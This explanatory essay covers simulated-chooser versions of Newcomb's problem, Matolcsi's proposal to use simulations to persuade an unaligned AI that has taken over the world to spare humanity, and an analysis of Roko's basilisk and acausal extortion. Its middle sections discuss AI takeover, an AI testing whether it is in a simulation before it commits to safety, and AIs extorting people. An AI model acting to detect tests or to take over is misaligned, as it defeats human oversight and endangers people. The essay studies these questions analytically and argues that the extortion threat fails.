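Neal takes only one box against a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts, and he does so without giving up causal decision theory. If the chooser might be the simulation, she has an ordinary causal reason to leave the thousand dollars, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the other box.

### The copy in the room

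In Neal's version, the predictor measures the chooser's brain and body in great detail while she is in the examination room. It then simulates her deliberations on a computer, finishing before she reaches the boxes, and puts in the million if the simulated woman takes one box. The simulated woman remembers being examined, sees two boxes and thinks about what to do. If she is conscious, neither she nor the original can tell from her own experience which of the two she is.

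Scott Aaronson made this argument in 2005, and Neal made it in 2006. Lewis had come close to it in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to build a replica of him and put it in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such simulations without noticing that they themselves might be the replica.

The table shows what the original receives in each case.

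| | You are the original; the copy takes one box | You are the original; the copy takes both | You are the copy; the original takes one box | You are the copy; the original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

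Two-boxing no longer dominates. Let p be your probability that you are the copy, and let M be the million and K the thousand, as before. A follower of CDT who wants the original to be rich should take one box when

p × M > (1 − p) × K, which means p > K/(M + K)

With the usual prizes, the threshold is just under 0.1 percent. Neal sets p at one half, which makes one-boxing worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. Even if the opaque box could hold only three times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 25 percent, still well below Neal's value.

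CDT's comparison doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, R. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $999,000 × R more than two-boxing. That is nearly twice CDT's figure when R is close to 1, because a follower of EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what the other woman does. The two figures are consistent, since each woman adds $499,500 on average by taking one box, and the original gains $999,000 if both do.

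Neal assumes that you know how the predictor works, but with these prizes you only need to suspect that it runs a conscious copy. Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that it does, in which case you are equally likely to be either woman. Then p is 0.5 percent, five times the threshold. So a follower of CDT has a reason to care about a predictor's record after all, since an extraordinary record may be evidence that it simulates people. The evidence is weaker if the predictor has mostly faced people with settled views, whom it could predict without simulating them.

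A predictor this powerful could also simulate you when there is no original person and no money. Neal sets that worry aside, and it gives you no reason to prefer either choice, because nobody gets anything whatever you do.

A purist might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since you can't be sure that the predictor has already acted. Neal would accept that, but say that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor of people is then impossible. Either way, he thinks one-boxers lose one of their best arguments, which is that many people find one-boxing obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. He can explain that intuition without giving up CDT.

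### Whether the copy cares, and whether it is conscious

The copy never gets to spend the money and presumably ceases to exist soon after it chooses. If, as the copy, you would care nothing about the original, then you have something at stake only if you are the original. You should therefore choose as if you are the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

The copy doesn't have to care much about the original, though. Suppose it values a dollar for the original at a fraction a of what the dollar is worth to the original. One-boxing is then better when p × a × M > (1 − p) × K. If p is one half, a only has to exceed one thousandth.

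Neal doubts that a copy's complete indifference to the original is coherent, since the copy thinks almost exactly as the original does and never learns that she isn't her. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about the person she is right now would have no reason to care about her own future. This last argument is weak. It would be selfish but coherent for a woman to care about the person who will wake up in her bed tomorrow and not about somebody else who resembles her. She would also have a reason to deliberate for as long as possible, in case she is the copy and the simulation ends when she decides. But few people are selfish in this way. The copy remembers the original's children and loves them, so she would presumably want them to have the million.

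Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a brain does, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. If functionalism is false, the simulation might be what philosophers call a zombie, behaving just as you do but feeling nothing. Neal says that you know you are not a zombie, so you would know that you are not the simulation. He would then treat the predictor like one that uses categories.

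A zombie that simulates you accurately will also say that it is conscious, conclude by the same reasoning that it is the original, and take both boxes. The predictor will then leave the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT can reply that the box was already empty when she chose, but then she must again defend two-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor.

### Copying a person and copying a program

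Nobody can make a perfect copy of a person, because according to the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. If classical physics were true, a predictor could in principle measure the position and speed of every molecule in your body without disturbing you, and calculate what you would do.

An imperfect copy might be good enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that creating a conscious being very like you is probably possible in principle, but that some people would quite often choose differently from their copies. A slight error in the copy could change their decisions. Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete" because predicting your choice might require reproducing you. The name is a joke based on a term for the hardest problems in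 a class. Even the sealed room in which Neal puts the chooser may be impossible to isolate perfectly.

None of these obstacles applies to an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed to let people copy their contents exactly. If the AI's surroundings are also digital, with no camera showing it the world outside, a predictor can forecast its choice perfectly by running a copy in identical surroundings on a faster machine. So an AI fits the role of chooser much better than a person does, and it has much better reason to wonder whether it is the copy.

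Neal warns that the right choice for an AI may not be the right choice for a person, because it is unclear how to count minds that run on computers. Two machines running the same program in identical surroundings might produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce two, a single machine that does every step twice to catch hardware errors might also produce two. If they produce one, changing the shade of a colour in one of the simulated rooms might create a second. The answer affects the size of the gain from one-boxing but not the choice. If there is only one mind, its single decision determines both what is in the box and what it takes, so one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing.

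### Three copies and a majority vote

A predictor that can't simulate you perfectly might run several simulations with small random differences. Neal analyzes the case where it runs three and predicts the majority choice. You could then be the original or any of the three copies, so you have a three-quarters chance of being a copy. But if you are a copy, your choice matters only when the other two copies disagree.

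Suppose you are sure that the others will all take one box. Your choice can't change the majority, so under CDT you should take both boxes, in case you are the original. But if you and your copies do this too often, the majority will sometimes take both boxes. Neal finds that the best policy is to randomise, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. On average, the original then gets eight cents more than a million dollars. Neal thinks even this tiny gain refutes the idea that you and your copies are one person who must always make the same choice.

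The same calculation can also lead to a worse outcome if you expect all the others to take *both* boxes. Your choice again can't change the majority, so you take both as well, and the original gets $1,000. None of you can do better by changing only your own choice, and CDT gives you no reason to expect the others to one-box. Logical decision theorists avoid the problem because they choose a policy for everyone who runs the same procedure. So CDT reliably favours one-boxing when the predictor runs a single copy, but with three copies its recommendation depends on what you expect the others to do.

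### An AI that cannot tell whether it has won

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes deliberately putting AIs in the chooser's position. He wants to give an unaligned AI, one whose goals don't match those of the people who built it, a reason to leave people alive if it ever takes over the world.

Suppose people build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and their descendants spread through much of the universe. The descendants use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion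 years. It must make this change early, before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

Now suppose that people fail, and an unaligned AI takes over the real Earth. It has to consider whether it is in one of these simulations. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let x be its probability that it is in a simulation of this kind, and suppose that otherwise its world is real. If it spares people, it gains ten planets in the first case and loses one in the second. Sparing them is better when

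10x > 1 − x

so x must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. This is Neal's threshold, K/(M + K), with one planet as the small prize and ten as the large one.

The simulated AI collects its own reward, so nobody has to assume it cares about an original. It also doesn't have to be a copy of any real AI. Matolcsi imagines that God tells two AIs that one of them is in a simulation and will get ten real planets for giving up a simulated one. One AI wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds look quite different. As long as neither can tell which of them is simulated, both should give up a planet.

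Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, with deductions for anyone it killed while taking over. He would give two to an AI that left only some people alive and free for good, or that killed everybody but kept copies of their minds running. An AI could get ten more by improving Earth in ways that he and its inhabitants approved of. The AI would have to guess what the simulators wanted, but he thinks this would be no harder than the guesses about human approval that AIs already make in training.

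Matolcsi doesn't claim that the idea is new. The earliest version he knows of is one that Rolf Nelson posted to the online message board SL4 in 2007. Nick Bostrom discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", in which an AI changes its behaviour because it thinks it may be in a simulation. Matolcsi wrote his post partly for future AIs to read, as evidence that people like us would want to run such simulations. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) had already addressed an unfriendly AI directly and given it reasons not to exterminate humanity.

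A related post, *alignment by default the simulation hypothesis*, sets a much lower threshold. Yudkowsky had calculated that if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The post argues that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to being in a simulation testing whether it spares its creators. But this is the right threshold only if passing the test would be worth as much to the AI as the whole output of the real Sun. If the reward is only a server to run on, an AI that wants paperclips would need to be far more confident that it was in a test.

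### Consciousness as a clue

Matolcsi worries about the ethics of creating whole societies that might suffer. He would prefer the simulated humans to be zombies, or characters played by willing actors from outside. If that isn't possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

Matolcsi can't protect the AI in the same way. If the simulators refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI that took over the real Earth would know that it wasn't in one of their simulations, and could kill everyone. For the same reason, an AI whose existence was constant misery might conclude that its world was real, because decent simulators would never have created it. He accepts this gap in his plan because he thinks it's more important not to create such lives.

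A commenter on the post doubts that anyone could use consciousness as a clue. Suppose a program has a function that reports whether its computer is painted red or blue, and the function always returns "blue". If there may be similar programs on red computers whose function also returns "blue", the program can't find out its computer's colour by calling the function. The commenter thinks that, if zombies are possible, people who look inward and find that they are conscious are in the same position. Another commenter disagrees, because a zombie has no experiences and so doesn't believe anything in the sense that matters.

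### What the number of simulations buys

Matolcsi suggests running so many simulations that a young AI would think it was probably in one. Soares replies that the number is irrelevant to an AI that cares about how many paperclips exist in total. Suppose people win in a share w of all the worlds like ours, and in each of those they pay simulated AIs P planets altogether. If AIs spare people, they lose one planet in each of the worlds where people failed and gain P in each of the others. So sparing people pays when

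w × P > 1 − w

Any offer above one planet is enough if people win half the time, but it takes about a million planets if they win one time in a million. Dividing P among a million AIs or giving it all to one makes no difference.

This agrees with the earlier calculation. If the simulators give ten planets each time, more simulations raise both x and the total reward, and the total is what persuades the AI. Matolcsi would still divide it into many small rewards, because the first AI to take over might not reason as Soares expects. An AI that follows CDT has a reason to spare people only if it thinks it might be in a simulation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that AIs with other decision theories wouldn't have to be simulated, as long as the people offering the reward could predict them well enough.

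Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objects that "two can play this game." An AI that has taken over the universe could run simulations to reassure its younger self. If people win in one world out of a hundred, AIs win in the rest, and each winner runs a million simulations, then AIs run 99 percent of the simulations. A young AI that thinks it is in a simulation would then have little reason to think that people are running the simulation.

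Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes far fewer resources than rewarding the AIs inside them. If the AI's simulations offer no reward, a young AI inside one gains and loses nothing by sparing people, so those simulations don't affect its choice. Its choice still depends on whether ten times its chance of being in one of our simulations is more than its chance of being in the real world. To cancel our offer, the AI would have to reward its simulated younger selves for killing people, by enough to outweigh what we offer. Matolcsi doubts that it would, since people want to save the Earth much more than a paperclip maker wants that particular planet.

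### How rare success might be

People who say that humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving AI usually mean that they are uncertain. Soares objects that this uncertainty doesn't determine w. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches, and w is the share of branches starting from today in which people win. People may win in nearly all of these branches or in almost none, and we don't know which. If winning would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, people survive in about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could barely secure a single star for the people in the other branches.

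Matolcsi thinks the odds are nowhere near that bad, and that survivors can offer more if success is rare. He also thinks a civilisation that resembled ours 200 years ago, and then did better, could run the simulations just as well as one that resembles ours today. The simulators might also make the AI's own estimate of w unreliable. They could simulate unusually careless people, so that an AI that took over a careless world couldn't assume all civilisations were as careless. They could even tamper with its reasoning so that it underestimated people's chances, though he isn't sure this would be ethical.

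He and Greenblatt then applied the argument to Soares's own career. Quantum chance affects who is conceived and who falls ill, so a few lucky tosses could produce another researcher as good as Soares, or give him an extra week of work. If 75 tosses still couldn't save the world, they argued, one person's work on AI safety would hardly matter, and Soares should perhaps buy mosquito nets instead. Soares replied that he had meant the figure for people who could already see the disaster coming. He agreed that 75 tosses could change a great deal if they came 50 years earlier.

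Survivors whose history split from ours long ago are more numerous, but they have many more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours in particular.

### Paying AIs with unknown goals

Soares also argued that survivors wouldn't know whom to reward, because they would struggle to work out what had killed everyone in the other branches. Perhaps humanity survives in 1 percent of branches, while another 1 percent end up full of paperclips, another 1 percent full of giant gold obelisks, and so on.

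Matolcsi says the simulators wouldn't have to guess what an AI wants, because they could simulate how such AIs arise and reward each one with whatever it turned out to want. A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are about 10^30 possible AIs, and nobody has that many planets to offer. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could choose at random which AIs to reward. If a certain AI takes over one world in 10^30 and the simulators also choose it one time in 10^30, its expected loss and expected reward shrink by the same factor, so the offer is as good as before.

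This works only if the simulators choose each kind of AI about as often as it really arises. Soares argued that they couldn't, because most of the AIs they thought of would never exist anywhere, so a real AI could be almost certain that it was real. Matolcsi offered him a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and called part of his argument "straightforwardly incorrect". Part of what persuaded him was that the simulators could wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample.

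Soares still thinks the simulation is a needless complication. Instead of hiding, the survivors could visit an AI that had destroyed its makers, ask whether it had kept copies of them, and buy the copies for a star. If AIs expected such buyers, they would have a reason to keep copies. But the buyers might be aliens with their own purposes, and people might not enjoy what was done with them. He therefore expects death, or possibly something very strange, rather than the quiet continuation of life on Earth that Matolcsi hopes to secure.

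### Whether the winners would pay

Even if all this works in principle, survivors would still have to give away planets to save people they could never meet. Soares suspects they would find better uses for the planets, partly because he thinks one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi replies that plenty of people would happily give up a few planets, which could come from their own share. He adds that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children should be willing to give up a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

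In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised what may be the most serious difficulty. Matolcsi had encouraged people to commit now to running the simulations later, but Wei Dai doesn't see anything they can do today that would bind them after they had survived. He compares the commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comics and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult will just ignore.

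Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep the promise if it cost only one part in a hundred million of his money. Wei Dai answers that this share seems trivial to us because extra money matters less the more we have. People who had everything they needed, and thought that twice the resources could do twice as much good, would feel the loss much more.

The AI doesn't know whether people will keep their word either. A commenter suggested that it would put the chance at 50 percent and still accept the deal. The arithmetic supports this if the AI was already fairly confident. For example, if it would otherwise see a 50 percent chance that it was in one of the simulations, this doubt lowers the chance to about 25 percent, still above the 1/11 needed to accept. But if doubt lowered the chance to 5 percent, the AI would reject the deal unless people raised the reward.

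Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, advised against committing to the proposal. It is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can't affect each other each act on a model of the other. Shlegeris thinks such trade could be dangerous, and that people should promise only to think carefully about the scheme once they are safe. Matolcsi largely accepted this, and now promises to support the simulations and help pay for them unless a serious new objection turns up.

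Greenblatt prefers to think of it as insurance. Imagine three planets, each with an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI. Each agrees in advance that if it survives, it will spend a thousandth of its resources on persuading the AIs on the other planets to spare their people. There is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one planet survives, in which case nobody has to die. Soares doubts that the risks are independent. If building a safe AI is too hard for civilisations like ours, nearly all the members of the pool will fail together. He adds that more competent civilisations wouldn't want to join a pool with humanity, which he compares to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour trying to buy cancer insurance.

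### What sparing people would cost

Sparing people might require the AI to give up much more than one planet. An AI in a hurry might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and leaving it habitable would slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but far more than ten planets. If aliens are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks the AI could lose as much as one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. He expects that survivors could offer one part in ten million in return. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the offer would be good enough if people won in more than one world in eleven.

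Matolcsi's proposal is least likely to work while the AI is still taking over. Using nuclear or biological weapons might improve the AI's chances, and Matolcsi admits that no number of planets would then outweigh the risk of losing the universe to a rival. The proposal might save the people who were still alive once the AI was secure. He also admits that an AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for ten that it can't. Some people who are shrewd about practical matters would never take such an argument seriously, and an AI might be like them.

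Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, doesn't think the idea should change what anyone does now. In his view, people can bargain for the safety of other worlds only in worlds where they survive, so they should try just as hard as before to avoid an AI takeover.

Soares also objected that simulators would be threatening AIs that care mainly about their own experiences, and he thinks a sensible AI ignores threats. If simulators create a million copies of such an AI and stop every copy that harms people, the AI might wish that nobody had created the copies. The simulators would also have had no reason to create them if they had expected the AI to ignore them. Matolcsi insists that this is an offer, because he would never punish an AI for refusing, and even an AI that harmed people could expect a server to run on.

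## Threats and rewards for what people did before the AI existed

Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about whether people would be threatening an AI or making it an offer. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It concerned a threat in the other direction, from a future AI to people in its past. The argument is known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, because merely reading it supposedly puts the reader in danger. It is the best-known example of acausal extortion, a threat meant to work without a message or any other contact, only because the victim models the threatener. The argument fails, and nobody has good reason to be afraid of it.

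### What Roko argued

Roko had in mind a benevolent superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed, designed to pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI could save a great many lives, so more people would die the longer it took to build. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing it. If people foresaw this, they would give more and the AI would arrive sooner. The AI would have the most reason to punish people who had thought about the argument, because they could best foresee what it would do.

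The argument needs five premises:

1. Such an AI will exist.
2. It follows a logical decision theory, so it cares how earlier choices depended on its own policy.
3. People today can model it well enough for its policy to affect what they do.
4. Punishing people who didn't help is worth the cost to the AI.
5. People give in to the threat.

Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI of this kind. Roko was not trying to get anybody to obey it. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute that hoped to build it, Roko said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

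Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the forum's users believed the argument. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* says that some users took it quite seriously, and presents it as a reason to donate to AI research. According to Bensinger, other users promptly rejected it, and the sites that describe it as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it that way. Yudkowsky later called the deletion a huge mistake. He says he never thought Roko was right, but worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. A few people were badly frightened, including one whose nightmares Roko had mentioned in the post.

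### The AI's existence and its decision theory

Someone may well build a superintelligence, but Roko's argument depends on one that would torture people for failing to help. Torture violates the human values that a benevolent AI is supposed to serve. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's answer that he would build a different AI if he expected a design to behave like this.

Later versions of the argument don't assume that the AI is benevolent. Whatever an AI wants, it is more likely to get it if it exists, so almost any AI might be glad that people had helped to create it. This makes the first premise more plausible. But an AI can be glad of help without having any reason to punish people who didn't give it.

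Roko's argument requires the AI to follow a logical decision theory because the AI acts after people have made their choices. An AI that followed CDT or EDT would have no more reason to punish people for those choices than to reward them. Some philosophers, including Schwarz, think the logical theories are mistaken, but an AI might follow a mistaken theory.

An AI that started out with CDT probably wouldn't turn itself into the kind of AI that Roko described. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example that helps explain why. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI. He will decide whether to attack the AI with a virus and demand money by predicting what a copy run from that code would do. Before he decides, the AI has time to rewrite itself so that it never pays, but this can't cause the copy to behave differently. So an AI that follows CDT has a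 reason to prepare for predictors who will examine it later, but not for those who examined it earlier. Likewise, it would have no reason to become an AI that punishes people for choices they made before it existed.

So its builders or its training would have to give it a logical decision theory from the start. That could happen, but the other three premises have more serious problems.

### When punishing pays

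An AI that is deciding whether to punish people faces the same inequality as one that is deciding whether to reward them. It has a reason to punish only if

s × b > c

where b is again the value of everyone's help, c is now the total cost of punishing those who refuse, and s is how much more likely people are to help because this AI really would punish them.

Threats deserve more attention than rewards because an AI that threatens people who refuse to help has nobody to punish if everyone gives in. With rewards, the more people the promise persuades to help, the more the AI has to give out.

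Suppose 1,000 people hear of the threat, and 50 are frightened enough to help. The AI gains 100 units from each person who helps and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. The help is worth 5,000 units in total, but the 50 people helped because they read something frightening on the internet, and they would have done the same if the AI were never going to punish anyone. Punishing the other 950 would therefore lose the AI 950 units and gain it nothing. The AI would benefit from punishing only if at least ten more people helped *because* it really punishes, and wouldn't have helped if they only believed it would.

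A superintelligence might be able to punish people with far fewer resources than this, so s might not have to be as high as 1 percent. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why an AI wouldn't use torture if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. It might if torture had that effect, but people cooperate because they fear torture, and that fear exists whether or not the torture ever happens.

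Suppose two possible futures look exactly alike to everyone alive today, but the AI punishes people who refused to help in only one of them. People today have read the same arguments and have the same fears in both, so the same people help. As long as nobody can tell which future is coming, s is zero, and punishing is a waste even if it takes very few resources.

### An AI that punishes as a matter of policy

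An updateless AI chooses the policy that looks best from a point of view before it learned what happened, and carries it out even if doing so no longer helps. The selfish hitchhiker reasons in much the same way when she pays for her rescue after reaching town, without asking whether paying helps her now. So the obvious objection to Roko, that an AI has nothing to gain from punishing anyone once it exists, wouldn't stop an updateless AI from punishing people if it had chosen that policy.

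This is a good reply to the objection, but the inequality already allows for it. An updateless AI still has to choose between at least two policies. It can punish people who refuse to help, or it can let them believe that it will and then do nothing. If people today can't tell these policies apart, both produce the same amount of help and the second uses fewer resources, just as the hitchhiker would keep her money if the driver couldn't read her face.

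An AI might instead try to commit to its threat so firmly that refusing looked hopeless. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions "commitment races", in which parties make incompatible commitments. Each has a reason to commit first, because the other must then either give in or fight. But a commitment influences only people who can find out about it, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't show anyone that it is committed. The people it would threaten can commit to refusing decades before anyone builds it.

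### Yudkowsky's account of the obstacles

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the threat wouldn't work. The LessWrong moderator Raemon reprints his statement in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). The statement begins with the obvious objection that punishing people uses resources and can't change the past. Yudkowsky admits that this objection relies on CDT, and that his own theory challenges the same kind of reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, so he goes on to argue further.

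The next obstacle Yudkowsky raises is a lack of knowledge. Even when both parties in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are trying to cooperate, each needs to know a good deal about how the other decides. In Roko's case, the AI "defects" by letting people believe in the punishment and never carrying it out, which is the outcome it would like best. It would have a reason to do otherwise only if people knew it well enough to help a real punisher and ignore a bluffer. Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth, himself included, has the knowledge to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to. Two advanced AIs might know enough about each other, but he asks why a person would go to such trouble just to give an AI a reason to hurt her.

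Yudkowsky also says there are other obstacles, which he won't publish in case somebody finds a way around them. These shouldn't reassure anyone much, because nobody can examine them, but the published arguments are strong enough without them.

Defenders of the threat were still posting on LessWrong in April 2026. One of their replies is that people don't need to understand a superintelligence's whole mind, because most of it has no bearing on whether the AI will punish them, and a simple argument might settle that question. If punishing is the best policy for such an AI, people who reason well should be a little more likely to conclude that it is. Their fear would then depend on the AI's policy after all, just as two calculators in different cities give the same answer to 7 × 8.

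This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, and it would be a serious problem if the simple argument had only one possible answer, but it has two. If a person would give in only to a real threat, punishing her benefits the AI, and if the AI would punish her, giving in may well be better for her. But if she would refuse, punishing her doesn't benefit the AI, and if the AI won't punish her, she loses nothing by refusing. Both outcomes are consistent, so she can't work out which one to expect from the simple argument alone, however carefully she reasons. She would also need to know the AI's goals, what it would give up by punishing her, what it believes about her and what other AIs it has to deal with, and people know almost nothing about any of these. An AI could also follow the simple argument to its conclusion and then decide not to act on it, and no one today could tell.

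Reading about the basilisk doesn't make anyone a target, because knowing an argument about an imaginary AI isn't the same as knowing how a real one decides. Raemon guesses that modelling an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it would take at least a planet-sized brain. A commenter adds that someone can understand a decision theory very deeply without being an agent that follows it.

About once a month, the forum's moderators hear from a new user worried about acausal extortion. Raemon thinks more explanation seldom helps, because people caught in a loop of anxiety can always find another special case to worry about. He suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends, and a conversation or two with someone who will take the worry seriously. If the worry persists, he recommends a therapist or psychiatrist. He knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and they aren't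 worried about extortion.

### Refusing to give in

Even if somebody could tell a real punisher from a bluffer, the threat would fail if she were the sort of person who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Fiona, who follows FDT. She would refuse to pay even after receiving a blackmail letter, because if she refuses, a blackmailer who is good at predicting her would never have sent it.

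Critics think ignoring threats is terrible advice once a blackmail letter has arrived, as in Schwarz's case of the one-dollar blackmailer. But nobody has received such a letter from a future AI, so people today are more like Parfit before he made himself ignore threats. Parfit agrees that becoming someone who ignores threats can be rational.

Roko's premises are in tension because the AI has a motive to extort people only if it follows a logical decision theory, but victims who follow the same kind of theory would refuse to give in. Yudkowsky recommended in 2010 that people accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at extortion. He thought this arrangement was obviously stable, though he admitted that he couldn't yet prove it.

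A follower of CDT can't refuse for Fiona's reason, and she should help if she is certain that the AI would otherwise punish her. But she has no good reason to believe the threat, so she can ignore it.

A policy of refusal can work even if people sometimes give in. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two people can share, say, $10 only if they agree on how to divide it. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than $5. In the example of the 1,000 people, the AI gained 100 units from one person's help and lost 1 by punishing one refusal. Making the threat would leave the AI worse off if fewer than one person in 101 gave in, even if everyone who gave in did so because the AI really punishes.

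People who want to help build an AI also have some bargaining power. A commenter on Bensinger's post thinks that anyone who accepts Roko's deal "got ripped off", because they could instead have resolved to build a rival AI out of spite unless this one went out of its way to please them. The comment is a joke, but if imagining a demand is enough to make it binding, it is unclear why only the AI should get to make demands.

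Not everyone wants AI systems to refuse all threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes prompts that instruct a language model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. One example of an ineffective threat is a deluded person threatening to kill an immortal being. Another is a protester threatening to stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product. An agent with these instructions would also have reason to ignore Roko's AI, because that AI's threat is severe but not credible.

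### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats and accept good trades, you have to tell them apart. The natural test is to ask what the other party would have done if it had no hope of influencing you. It is making a threat if it will treat you worse than that for refusing, and an offer if it will treat you better than that for agreeing.

Suppose an AI takes over the world and spares only the people who helped to create it. This carries out a threat against everyone else if the AI would otherwise have left people alone, but rewards the helpers if it would otherwise have killed everyone and used the Earth for raw materials. The same people live and die in both cases, so to know whether you should have refused to help, you would have to know what the AI would have done in a situation that never arose. Soares and Matolcsi had the same difficulty with simulated AIs.

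Roko's case is more clearly a threat, because the AI would have no reason to torture anybody except to influence them. But by the same test, a prison sentence for theft is also a threat, and few people think everyone should ignore the law. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that threats can be desirable when they deter harmful behaviour. It also warns that AI agents that can bind themselves to keep promises may also be able to bind themselves to carry out threats. So "refuse all threats" is too simple a rule for dealing with AIs that exist and can show that they mean what they say, though it works better against an AI that can't show this.

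A policy of refusing threats gives no reason to turn down rewards for past help, because those rewards would count as offers. One commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* had met two people who each hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Their hope has the same weakness as the fear of punishment.

### If other AIs want the opposite

Even if one AI would punish people for not helping it, another might punish them for helping. Two AIs with different goals would each prefer to have been built instead of the other, so anyone who helped one would have reduced the other's chances of being built. An AI opposed to extortion might also want to discourage people from giving in to threats.

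Suppose that helping makes you worse off by 1 unit and being punished makes you worse off by 10 million. The table shows your average gain from helping under three sets of guesses.

| Chance that an AI punishes you for not helping | Chance that an AI punishes you for helping | Expected gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 1 in a million | +19 |
| 2 in a million | 2 in a million | −1 |
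| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | −21 |

Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to know which row is closest to the truth. The incentive may be large, but it could favour either helping or refusing. The loss from helping is much more certain, and it may be far more than 1 unit, because hurrying to build a superintelligence could make it more likely that people build one that kills them.

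Philosophers raise a similar objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to act as if God exists, since you gain heaven if you are right and lose only some time and effort if you are wrong. The "many gods" objection is that some other god might punish you for worshipping the wrong one, or might reward honest doubt. Roko's argument avoids another difficulty with the wager, which is that infinite prizes are hard to compare. If heaven is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it has infinite value.

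*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses a finite version called Pascal's mugging. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens an AI that wants paperclips, saying he will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a small amount of resources. The AI might give in if it thought there was one chance in a trillion that he was telling the truth. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals to make itself immune to such threats. A person needs some protection too, because otherwise anyone could control her by describing a bad enough punishment.

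Defenders of the basilisk say, with some justification, that it is much more plausible than Pascal's gods or the mugger. Many experts expect people to build a superintelligence, perhaps soon, whereas nobody expects the mugger to control the universe. An AI that wanted people to have helped it is also easier to imagine than one that wanted them not to, because existing is useful for almost any goal. More people have thought about Roko's version than about its opposite, which might make people more likely to respond to it. AIs with different goals might even agree to extort humans, and leave humans out of any agreement against extortion, much as people leave animals out of their own agreements.

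Most of this concerns what AIs would like people to have done, and doesn't show that they would punish anyone for doing something else. An AI also benefits only from help that makes *it* more likely to exist, and small changes in how people build AI could easily lead to a different one. Someone who gives money to a laboratory today has no idea which future AI she is helping. An alliance of AIs might care less about which of its members existed. But people can't tell an alliance that will punish them from one that won't, so an alliance has no more reason to punish them than a single AI has.

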